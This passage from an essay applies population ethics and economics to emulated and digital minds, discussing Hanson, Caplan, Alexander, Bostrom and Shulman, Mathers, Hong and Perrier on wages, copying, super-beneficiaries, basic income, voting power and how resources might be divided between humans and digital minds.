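So far the neutral level has been an assumption. Hanson argues from history that almost all animals have lived near subsistence, as did almost all humans until a few centuries ago and as a billion people do today. Caplan, who quotes the passage in *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, replies that no middle-class parent would be comforted to hear this about their own child. The history shows only that such lives are common, so Cowie's outsiders could still disagree about whether it was fine to create them.

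Hanson's better argument is that em poverty would lack most of what makes human poverty bad. Ems need not be hungry, sick, dirty or in pain. They could spend their leisure in beautiful virtual worlds and retire when they could no longer compete, and most of their neighbours would be equally poor. Hanson also expects them to be workaholics, working perhaps 12 hours of each day as they experience it. If his argument is right, the neutral level for an em could be well below its running cost, and free copying might make too few ems.

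Caplan asks why employers would leave out the pain when they could threaten ems with it to make them work harder. Hanson answers that research on motivation finds such threats useful only for routine physical labour. Caplan objects on Econlib that this research covers workers who are free to quit, and that fear worked well on Stalin's nuclear scientists, who could not quit. He adds that slave-owners often punished people wastefully because they could not tell how much each could do, whereas an employer would know this about an em from its many copies.

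One weapons programme is weak evidence that fear produces the best work. But fear would only have to help a little, since competition would spread any practice that cut costs by a few per cent. The law therefore matters a great deal. Hanson expects that ems will usually have a right to end their lives, and he argues that owning slaves brings little profit when free workers cost hardly more than the hardware they run on.

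Caplan also expects employers to copy the most robot-like people, humble workaholics with almost no personal life. Hanson replied in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that the most productive people he knows are nothing like that, and he asked Caplan for examples. They also disagree about consciousness. According to Hanson, Caplan doesn't think robots can be conscious. If they can't, ems have no welfare, and their number matters only for its effect on humans.

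The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander takes selection further in his *Book review* of *The Age of Em* (2016). Employers could give ems the equivalent of stimulants without the bodily side effects, and could control the parts of their minds that produce reward. The result might be workers who never have, or want, a thought about anything except their task. Alexander isn't sure what it would mean for such workers to be conscious. He concedes that it is hard to object on utilitarian grounds to ems who are really happy working eighteen hours a day, but he still objects because he values things besides happiness.

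In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson points out that Alexander, who has a full-time job and writes long essays in his spare time, is the sort of person an em economy would copy. Breaks make people more productive, and letting their minds wander helps them notice problems they would miss while focused. This is a fair answer for early ems, which nobody would understand well enough to redesign. It is weaker for later ones, and Hanson says he can offer no long-term assurances.

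Hanson and Alexander are partly addressing different questions. Hanson defends the claim that ems would have good lives by their own standards. Alexander's worst case could meet that test, since an em with its reward centre switched on might feel wonderful. On a total view that counts only pleasure, a world full of such ems could be very good. Anyone who shares Alexander's values would have to measure welfare by more than how the em feels, which would raise the neutral level.

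In Hanson's account, an em agrees to be copied only if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which should keep wages from falling below the neutral level. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) doubt that consent is enough protection. Somebody might engineer that consent, or one unusually compliant individual might copy itself into "an enormous exploited underclass". They want society to regulate the reproduction of digital minds so that each has an adequately good life, and they oppose making minds that will probably be miserable, even ones that would be glad to exist.

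Competition would make the problem worse even if nobody engineered anything. Suppose ems judge correctly on average whether a copy's life would be good, but some are too optimistic and others too pessimistic. The optimists will accept the lowest wages, so their copies will fill the profession. Selection for people who "value life even when life is hard", as Hanson puts it, could favor people whose lives really do go well on little, or people who agree too easily. In the first case, the neutral level falls along with the wage, but in the second it stays where it was, and the economy ends up like the row of the table with 174 ems and a total welfare of −39.

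### Short lives, fast minds and identical copies

The example assumes that all ems run at the same speed and live equally long, but their speeds and lifespans would vary. Hanson expects the typical em to run a thousand times faster than a human, and hardware costs to be roughly proportional to speed. For about the same money, an investor could run one fast em or a thousand at human speed. Either option would produce a thousand years of experience per calendar year, but the second population would be a thousand times larger by headcount.

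In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that what a mind gains from a longer life should be measured in subjective time, the time it experiences. The rule still works if N is the amount of subjective time lived per year, and wages, running cost and the neutral level are measured per unit of subjective time.

Lifespan is more difficult. In Hanson's picture, temporary copies called spurs do most of the labor. Each spur is made for a task, often one lasting a subjective hour, and then retires or ends. Measured in subjective time, twelve one-hour spurs count the same as one em working for twelve hours. Shulman and Bostrom worry about the endings because these minds would be mature and able to live for a very long time, but would likely get almost none of it. If dying young is a serious deprivation, these minds have a strong claim to resources for a longer life.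 If death is bad in itself, rapid turnover is worse because it causes more deaths per year lived.

Suppose a deletion is as bad as losing ten minutes of good life. An em who lives for fifty years would lose a negligible share of its life's value, but a spur that lives for an hour would lose a sixth. If the spur's wage is near the neutral level, its hour of life is worth very little, so almost any fixed harm from deletion would outweigh it. On this view, a spur's wage must be further above the neutral level than a long-lived em's for the spur to be worth making.

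Hanson expects ems to see the end of a spur as something they choose not to remember, and he once compared it to forgetting a party because you were too drunk. He also expects competition to favour ems who feel this way, so their attitude is not independent evidence that they are right. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the original. If it is another instance, deleting it after an hour destroys some memories without killing anyone.

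Employers could also retire spurs to very slow hardware, which Hanson says would be cheap. But the retirees would accumulate. If each ran at a thousandth of working speed, the retirees from a thousand one-hour tasks would together need about as much hardware as one em running at working speed.

Whether identical copies count twice is a separate question. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two runs of the same program produce twice as much experience as one, other things being equal. Anyone who disagreed would have to accept that running an exact second copy of a mind in agony does no further harm. In an economy, working copies would seldom stay identical, because they would do different tasks and soon have different experiences.

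Hanson leans towards counting copies as separate individuals for that reason. The choice affects who counts as poor, since a family of a million copies is either a million poor individuals or one very rich one. Hughes generally agrees but makes an exception for copies so tightly networked that they share a single consciousness.

### What the other views imply

People who judge a distant future don't seem to use any of these standards. *Choices*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, cites a study in which people compared possible societies in 2050. They cared mostly about how honest, warm and friendly the inhabitants would be, and very little about population, pleasure or poverty. The formal views do imply definite answers about the 83 ems in the example, though the answers below are inferred from the definitions of those views, not taken from their defenders.

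On the average view, free copying makes far too many ems. Every additional em lowers the wage, so average welfare among ems is highest when there are hardly any. There are still far too many if the average includes humans. If ten humans have welfare 2 and 83 ems have welfare zero, the average is about 0.2. Even if copying doubled what each human consumed, the average would be only about 0.3, compared with 2 if there were no ems.

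The critical-level view is also unfavourable to free copying. Suppose the critical level is 0.1, the welfare of an em consuming about 1.1s. The best wage is then 1.49s, which 22 ems can earn. The 83 neutral lives count as a loss of about 8, so having no ems would be better than having those 83. Short lives make the result worse if the level applies to a whole life, because a spur that lives for an hour can't accumulate enough welfare to reach it. The length of a life makes no difference if the level applies to each hour.

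On the generation-relative view, the answer depends on who is already alive. Suppose they are humans who own all the hardware and land. If they give ems no weight, the best number of ems for them is the one at which an em's marginal product equals its running cost, which is also where free copying stops. If they give ems some weight, they should make fewer than that, because each extra copy enriches the owners by lowering the other ems' wages. Dasgupta's result for humans is the opposite, since giving newcomers less weight makes the best population smaller.

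Once ems exist, they are also part of the present generation, and further copying lowers their wages. If they counted only their own interests and, at half weight, those of new copies, they would stop copying when the wage fell to 1.82s. On the total view, they should continue until it fell to 1.35s. The human owners would still gain from every additional copy until the wage reached s.

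## How humans and digital minds could share resources

### Designing the welfare function

In Meade's problem, nature fixes how much welfare a person gets from a given amount of consumption, and only the number of people can be chosen. The same is true of ems. But people who build a digital mind from scratch also choose its welfare function, because they decide what it enjoys and how little it needs.

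Take Atkinson's case again, in which total resources, R, are fixed. Let a mind of some design have welfare k · ln(c/z), where z is its neutral level and k measures how strongly consumption affects it. Each mind should then consume about 2.72 times its own neutral level, whatever its design, and the greatest possible total welfare is

k · R / (2.72 · z)

On the total view, the design with the highest ratio of k to z should therefore get everything.

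Shulman and Bostrom use the term super-beneficiary for a being that is far more efficient than a human at turning resources into well-being. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined such a being, the "utility monster", in 1974 as an objection to utilitarianism, which would apparently require sacrificing everyone else to it. Shulman and Bostrom describe nine ways in which digital minds could become super-beneficiaries. These involve making more minds, minds that need fewer resources, or minds with greater well-being.

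Copying could make digital minds very numerous. Mathers, in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that numbers don't belong on the list. A billion digital minds may together have a stronger claim on resources than a million, but their number doesn't make them any better at turning resources into well-being, individually or as a group. This objection is right, so a large population could have enormous claims on resources without turning them into well-being efficiently.

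Digital minds may also be cheaper to support, since a virtual house costs less than a real one. In Shulman and Bostrom's hypothetical example, the energy that sustains one human for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, providing 120 times as much life. Mathers points out that they offer little evidence about the actual ratio beyond the long fall in hardware prices.

Designers could also change the size of minds. If welfare grows more slowly than resource use as minds get bigger, the most efficient population is a vast number of tiny minds, and insects may already outweigh humans in total welfare. If welfare grows faster, a few giant minds are best. For example, if welfare rises with resource use to the power 0.9, replacing one mind with a thousand that each use a thousandth of the resources doubles total welfare. If the power is 1.1, merging a thousand minds into one doubles it.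 Human-sized minds would be the most efficient only if welfare stopped growing faster than resource use near our own size, which Shulman and Bostrom consider an unlikely coincidence. Even then, the best mind of that size need not be built like ours. Much of the human cortex processes detailed images, yet blind people seem just as aware as anyone else, so a more efficient mind might leave out that processing.

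The other paths put more well-being into each life, and which of them matter depends on what well-being is. If it is pleasure, designers could remove the boredom and tolerance that dull human enjoyment, and might create pleasures more intense than any human's. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures because an animal can lose all its future offspring in moments, as in a fire, but can't gain nearly as much from a single meal or mating. A designer wouldn't face that constraint. Mathers worries that a mind that never tired of a pleasure might get stuck on it, which would be bad for the mind if a good life needs a balance of different goods.

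If well-being is getting what one wants, a digital mind could want something trivially easy to satisfy, such as that at least fourteen stars exist. Some philosophers don't count unreasonable desires, but a digital mind could also want love and knowledge and find them in virtual reality, using few resources. Defining stronger desires than a human's is harder, because doubling every number in a utility function doesn't change the choices it describes. On theories that list objective goods, such as achievement and moral virtue, a digital mind could have more of these goods than any human. A faster mind would also experience more subjective time each year.

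### Whether to create super-beneficiaries

On the total view, a future without super-beneficiaries would waste most of its potential value. The philosopher Nicholas Agar argued against creating "posthumans", beings with greater moral status, power or capacity for well-being than humans have. As Shulman and Bostrom present the argument, such beings would have the dominant claim to scarce resources once they existed, so humans have a reason not to create them. The argument works only if it is acceptable not to create a very happy being, as the person-affecting view holds.

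Shulman and Bostrom object that a strict person-affecting view would also give us no reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. Mathers replies that they conflate the claim that creating happy people is not good with the claim that an act is good only if it makes somebody better off. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the second, and so can still condemn acts that leave future people with worse lives. The logic is sound, but Broome's example of the couple and the child shows how hard it is to treat new happy lives as neutral without contradiction.

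Person-affecting reasons can also favour super-beneficiaries. Bostrom and Shulman think a human could survive as an emulation, and an emulated person who could afford to run fast might gain thousands of subjective years. On asymmetric versions of the view, we have no reason to create happy minds but a strong reason not to create miserable ones. In one variant, the future must contain at least as much happiness as misery, so people might have to create happy super-beneficiaries to offset minds that suffer.

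Someone unsure which view is right could weigh each one by its probability and by how much is at stake if it is true. The total view then tends to determine the choice even if it is probably false. A 1 per cent chance that it is true would be enough if more than 99 times as much were at stake under it as under its rival. Shulman and Bostrom find it more plausible that someone who is unsure should set aside at least some resources for existing humans.

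### Income and votes

Once super-beneficiaries exist, simple utilitarianism would leave humans with very little. Suppose digital minds have a neutral level of consumption 1/120 as high as the human one and otherwise respond to consumption as humans do. Maximising total welfare would then leave each human with 2.72 times the digital neutral level, which is about 2 per cent of the human one. Shulman and Bostrom agree that a utilitarian would have to let humanity perish once humans were no longer useful. Many ethical theories reject this because they treat giving away one's own wealth as admirable but optional and forbid taking other people's.

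More widely accepted principles, such as paying everyone the same basic income, also cause trouble. Suppose digital minds start at a tenth of the human number and double every month, while a fixed fund pays every mind equally. After ten months there are about 102 digital minds for each human, and each recipient gets about 1/94 of the original payment, so a stipend of $1,000 a month has fallen to less than $11. A digital mind might be able to live on that, but a human couldn't. Letting the fund grow with the economy wouldn't solve the problem if minds could be copied freely. In Hanson's model, if the fund received a constant share of output, the payment to each worker would halve every two years.

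Mathers replies that fairness doesn't require equal payments. Disabled people in many countries receive benefits that others don't, and few people call this unfair, so a state could pay humans more because they cost more to keep alive. Paying humans more answers the charge of discrimination but only delays the shortage. If a human needs 120 times as much as a digital mind and the fund pays in proportion to need, payments still fall to 1/94 of their original level after about 17 months.

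Giving each mind one vote would transfer power even sooner. In the same example, digital minds start with 9 per cent of the votes, gain a majority during the fourth month and have 99 per cent after ten months. They could then rewrite tax and property law. Their makers might hold the real power, since a company or state could mass-produce minds that reliably supported its cause. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that a society with this technology must either change the principle of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds.

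Shulman and Bostrom test possible remedies by asking whether we would accept them for humans who could reproduce as easily as digital minds. They imagine people who could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor. This would soon bankrupt any welfare system, so governments would probably limit births. They could require parents to post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs, or issue a limited number of birth permits. If people could duplicate themselves, the law might make them share their voting power with their copies.

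A bond makes creators pay costs that would otherwise fall on the public. At 5 per cent interest, a mind that costs $100 a year to run would need a $2,000 bond to cover its costs indefinitely. But a bond would do little to keep wages up, because investors could still profit from copies that earned more than they cost to run. Sharing votes would stop people from winning elections by copying themselves, though a mind designed from scratch has no original whose vote it could share. Vote sharing would also leave each of a thousand copies with a thousandth of a vote, even after they had begun to lead separate lives.

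Governments could instead favour humans openly. States already give more to their own citizens than to poorer foreigners, and some philosophers defend a similar loyalty to their own species. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used such arguments to justify oppressing other humans and abusing animals. Loyalty to one's community would also extend to the digital minds who worked in it, and might put them ahead of distant human strangers.

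Some people want to deny AIs any rights because they fear that even a few would lead to a population explosion, then demands for votes, and finally human powerlessness. Barnett rejected this argument in an online exchange. Barnett argued that humans would own a smaller share of the world's wealth, but their wealth could still grow because a larger population brings innovation and trade. Barnett added that the Malthusian problem isn't unique to AIs, since a human population that grew by 1 per cent a year would be more than 10^43 times as large after 10,000 years. Where resources are scarce, property rights should slow population growth by making each new mind expensive.

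Barnett's critic replied that creators might leave society to pay most of the long-term cost of the minds they made, and that people want autonomy as well as wealth. Another participant suggested giving AIs the right to own property and make contracts, but no claim to housing or cash. That would remove the drain on public funds but do little for humans who depend on their work for income.

### How large a share?

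Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways to divide the world's resources: all to humans, all to super-beneficiaries, or 99.99 per cent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans. On the total view, the third division is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom think it might also be more than 90 per cent as good for humans as keeping everything, because digital minds would make the world much richer. If wealth grew a millionfold, the human share would be 100 times today's total.

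Mathers complains that they never explain the 90 per cent. Presumably they assume that extra wealth matters less to people the richer they are, but how much less depends on the welfare formula. Average consumption in Atkinson's figures was about 20 times the neutral level. After millionfold growth, the same number of humans would consume 2,000 times the neutral level under the compromise, or 20 million times if they kept everything. With Atkinson's logarithm, the compromise would give them only 45 per cent of the welfare they would have if they kept everything, but with Dasgupta's formula and σ = 1 it would give them over 99.9 per cent.

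So humans give up almost no welfare under the compromise only if their welfare levels off as they get more resources. Mathers notes that Bostrom had earlier suggested a rich civilisation might find new, resource-intensive ways to keep raising it. If welfare grows logarithmically with resources, humans would need about 19 per cent of all resources to get 90 per cent of the possible welfare.

Bostrom and Shulman later suggested several minimum shares for humanity, and find the larger ones harder to defend. One is a quadrillionth of the accessible universe for each person, or 0.0008 per cent for eight billion people. Another is a significant fraction for humanity as a whole, such as 10 per cent. On the total view, that would lose a tenth of the possible value, but the conflict may be milder than it seems because the view gives no weight to where or when good lives occur. Super-beneficiaries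 could have distant galaxies in the far future while humans kept what was nearby. Both sides also have reason to prevent anyone from creating extremely miserable minds.

Shulman and Bostrom's division is a compromise between moral views, whereas Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, looks for a single view that would recommend a similar division. Suppose the resources that support one happy human could support ten super-beneficiaries, each with 100 times as much well-being. Replacing the human with the ten raises both total and average welfare, so by either standard each replacement improves the world, until no humans are left. Giving extra weight to the worse off doesn't prevent this, because each replacement exchanges one happy life for ten happier ones. A strict person-affecting view blocks the argument, but only by making different populations impossible to compare.

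Hong's solution is to give priority to worse-off groups. If W_s is the total well-being of super-beneficiaries and W_h that of humans, the value of the world is

g(W_s) + g(W_h)

where g rises more and more slowly. If super-beneficiaries are 1,000 times as efficient as humans and g is the square root, the best human share is about 0.1 per cent. If they are 10,000 times as efficient, it is 0.01 per cent, which matches Shulman and Bostrom's figure. If g is the logarithm, humans get half, however efficient the super-beneficiaries are.

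Because the result depends so heavily on g, the match with Shulman and Bostrom's figure is weak support for either proposal. The result also depends on what counts as a group. With the logarithm, dividing digital minds into ten groups would cut the human share from a half to an eleventh. Hong suggests that a grouping matters when it helps to explain large differences in well-being, but doesn't offer a full theory. Hong concedes that it could be better to add one mediocre life to a small, rich group than to double the well-being of everyone in a huge, poor one.

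### Keeping the bargain

Humans and digital minds might both welcome a compromise before they knew which side would be stronger. Later, humans would be a small minority, and the digital majority could use human wealth far more efficiently. Bostrom and Shulman share Caplan's worry that, because digital minds would run faster, one human lifetime would contain too many wars and seizures of property.

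Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold the agreement and would design later generations to do the same. AIs could also act as enforcers. Two parties that distrust each other might build an enforcer together, though this fails if one can hide a weakness in it that the other cannot detect.

It is doubtful whether minds designed to accept an arrangement have really consented to it. Parents teach their children loyalty, but many people would object to parents who instilled it by genetic engineering. Shulman and Bostrom see two differences between engineering a child and designing a digital mind. A child has natural default preferences, whereas programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences. An engineered human might also have suppressed desires that conflict with the loyalty, while designers could perhaps make a digital mind whose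 desires do not conflict.

This is a reasonable defence of designing preferences, but the resulting agreement isn't evidence that the terms are fair, because designers could make minds that accepted worse terms just as readily. Shulman and Bostrom's better argument is that societies already protect minorities that are expensive to support, including elderly people, white rhinos and the British royal family.

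### Who counts?

All these proposals assume that digital minds have welfare. Economists usually assume that only people's welfare counts and treat machines as equipment. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) examines how this distinction affects the first welfare theorem, a standard result that competitive markets, under certain conditions, reach an efficient outcome, in which nobody could become better off without somebody else becoming worse off. Perrier's version requires society to classify each AI system before trading starts as a tool, which has no welfare of its own; a delegate, which acts on someone else's behalf; an agent, which counts because it makes its own economic decisions; or a welfare subject, which counts for some other reason, such as being conscious.

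Whether an outcome is efficient can depend on whether an AI is classified as a tool or a welfare subject. Suppose a firm could make an AI's work pleasant without making anyone else worse off. Leaving the work unpleasant is efficient if the AI is a tool, but inefficient if it is a welfare subject, because the change would make the AI better off. In a second paper with the same main title, Perrier adds that copying, merging and splitting change the list of agents, so economists also need a rule for who counts as the same agent over time.

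*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reduces the choice to a number between 0 and 1. The resources that AI agents consume without human verification are a pure loss at 0 and count as the welfare of humanity's successors at 1. Market prices can't show which number is right, because an AI system's earnings and spending aren't evidence that it feels anything.

Pope Leo XIV's position amounts to choosing 0. Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development* reports that he told AI scientists on 30 October 2026 that "machines are tools, not persons". Perfil's *León XIV alertó sobre el poder de los agentes de IA* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI systems feel neither joy nor pain. If he is right, they have no claim to a share of resources.

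The Pope also warned that granting AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility and leave people who suffer harm "to confront a faceless entity". That concern would remain even if AI systems had welfare, and it is a good reason to keep their makers liable for the harm the systems cause. But governments could still protect digital minds without treating them as legal persons, as they already do for animals by restricting cruelty.
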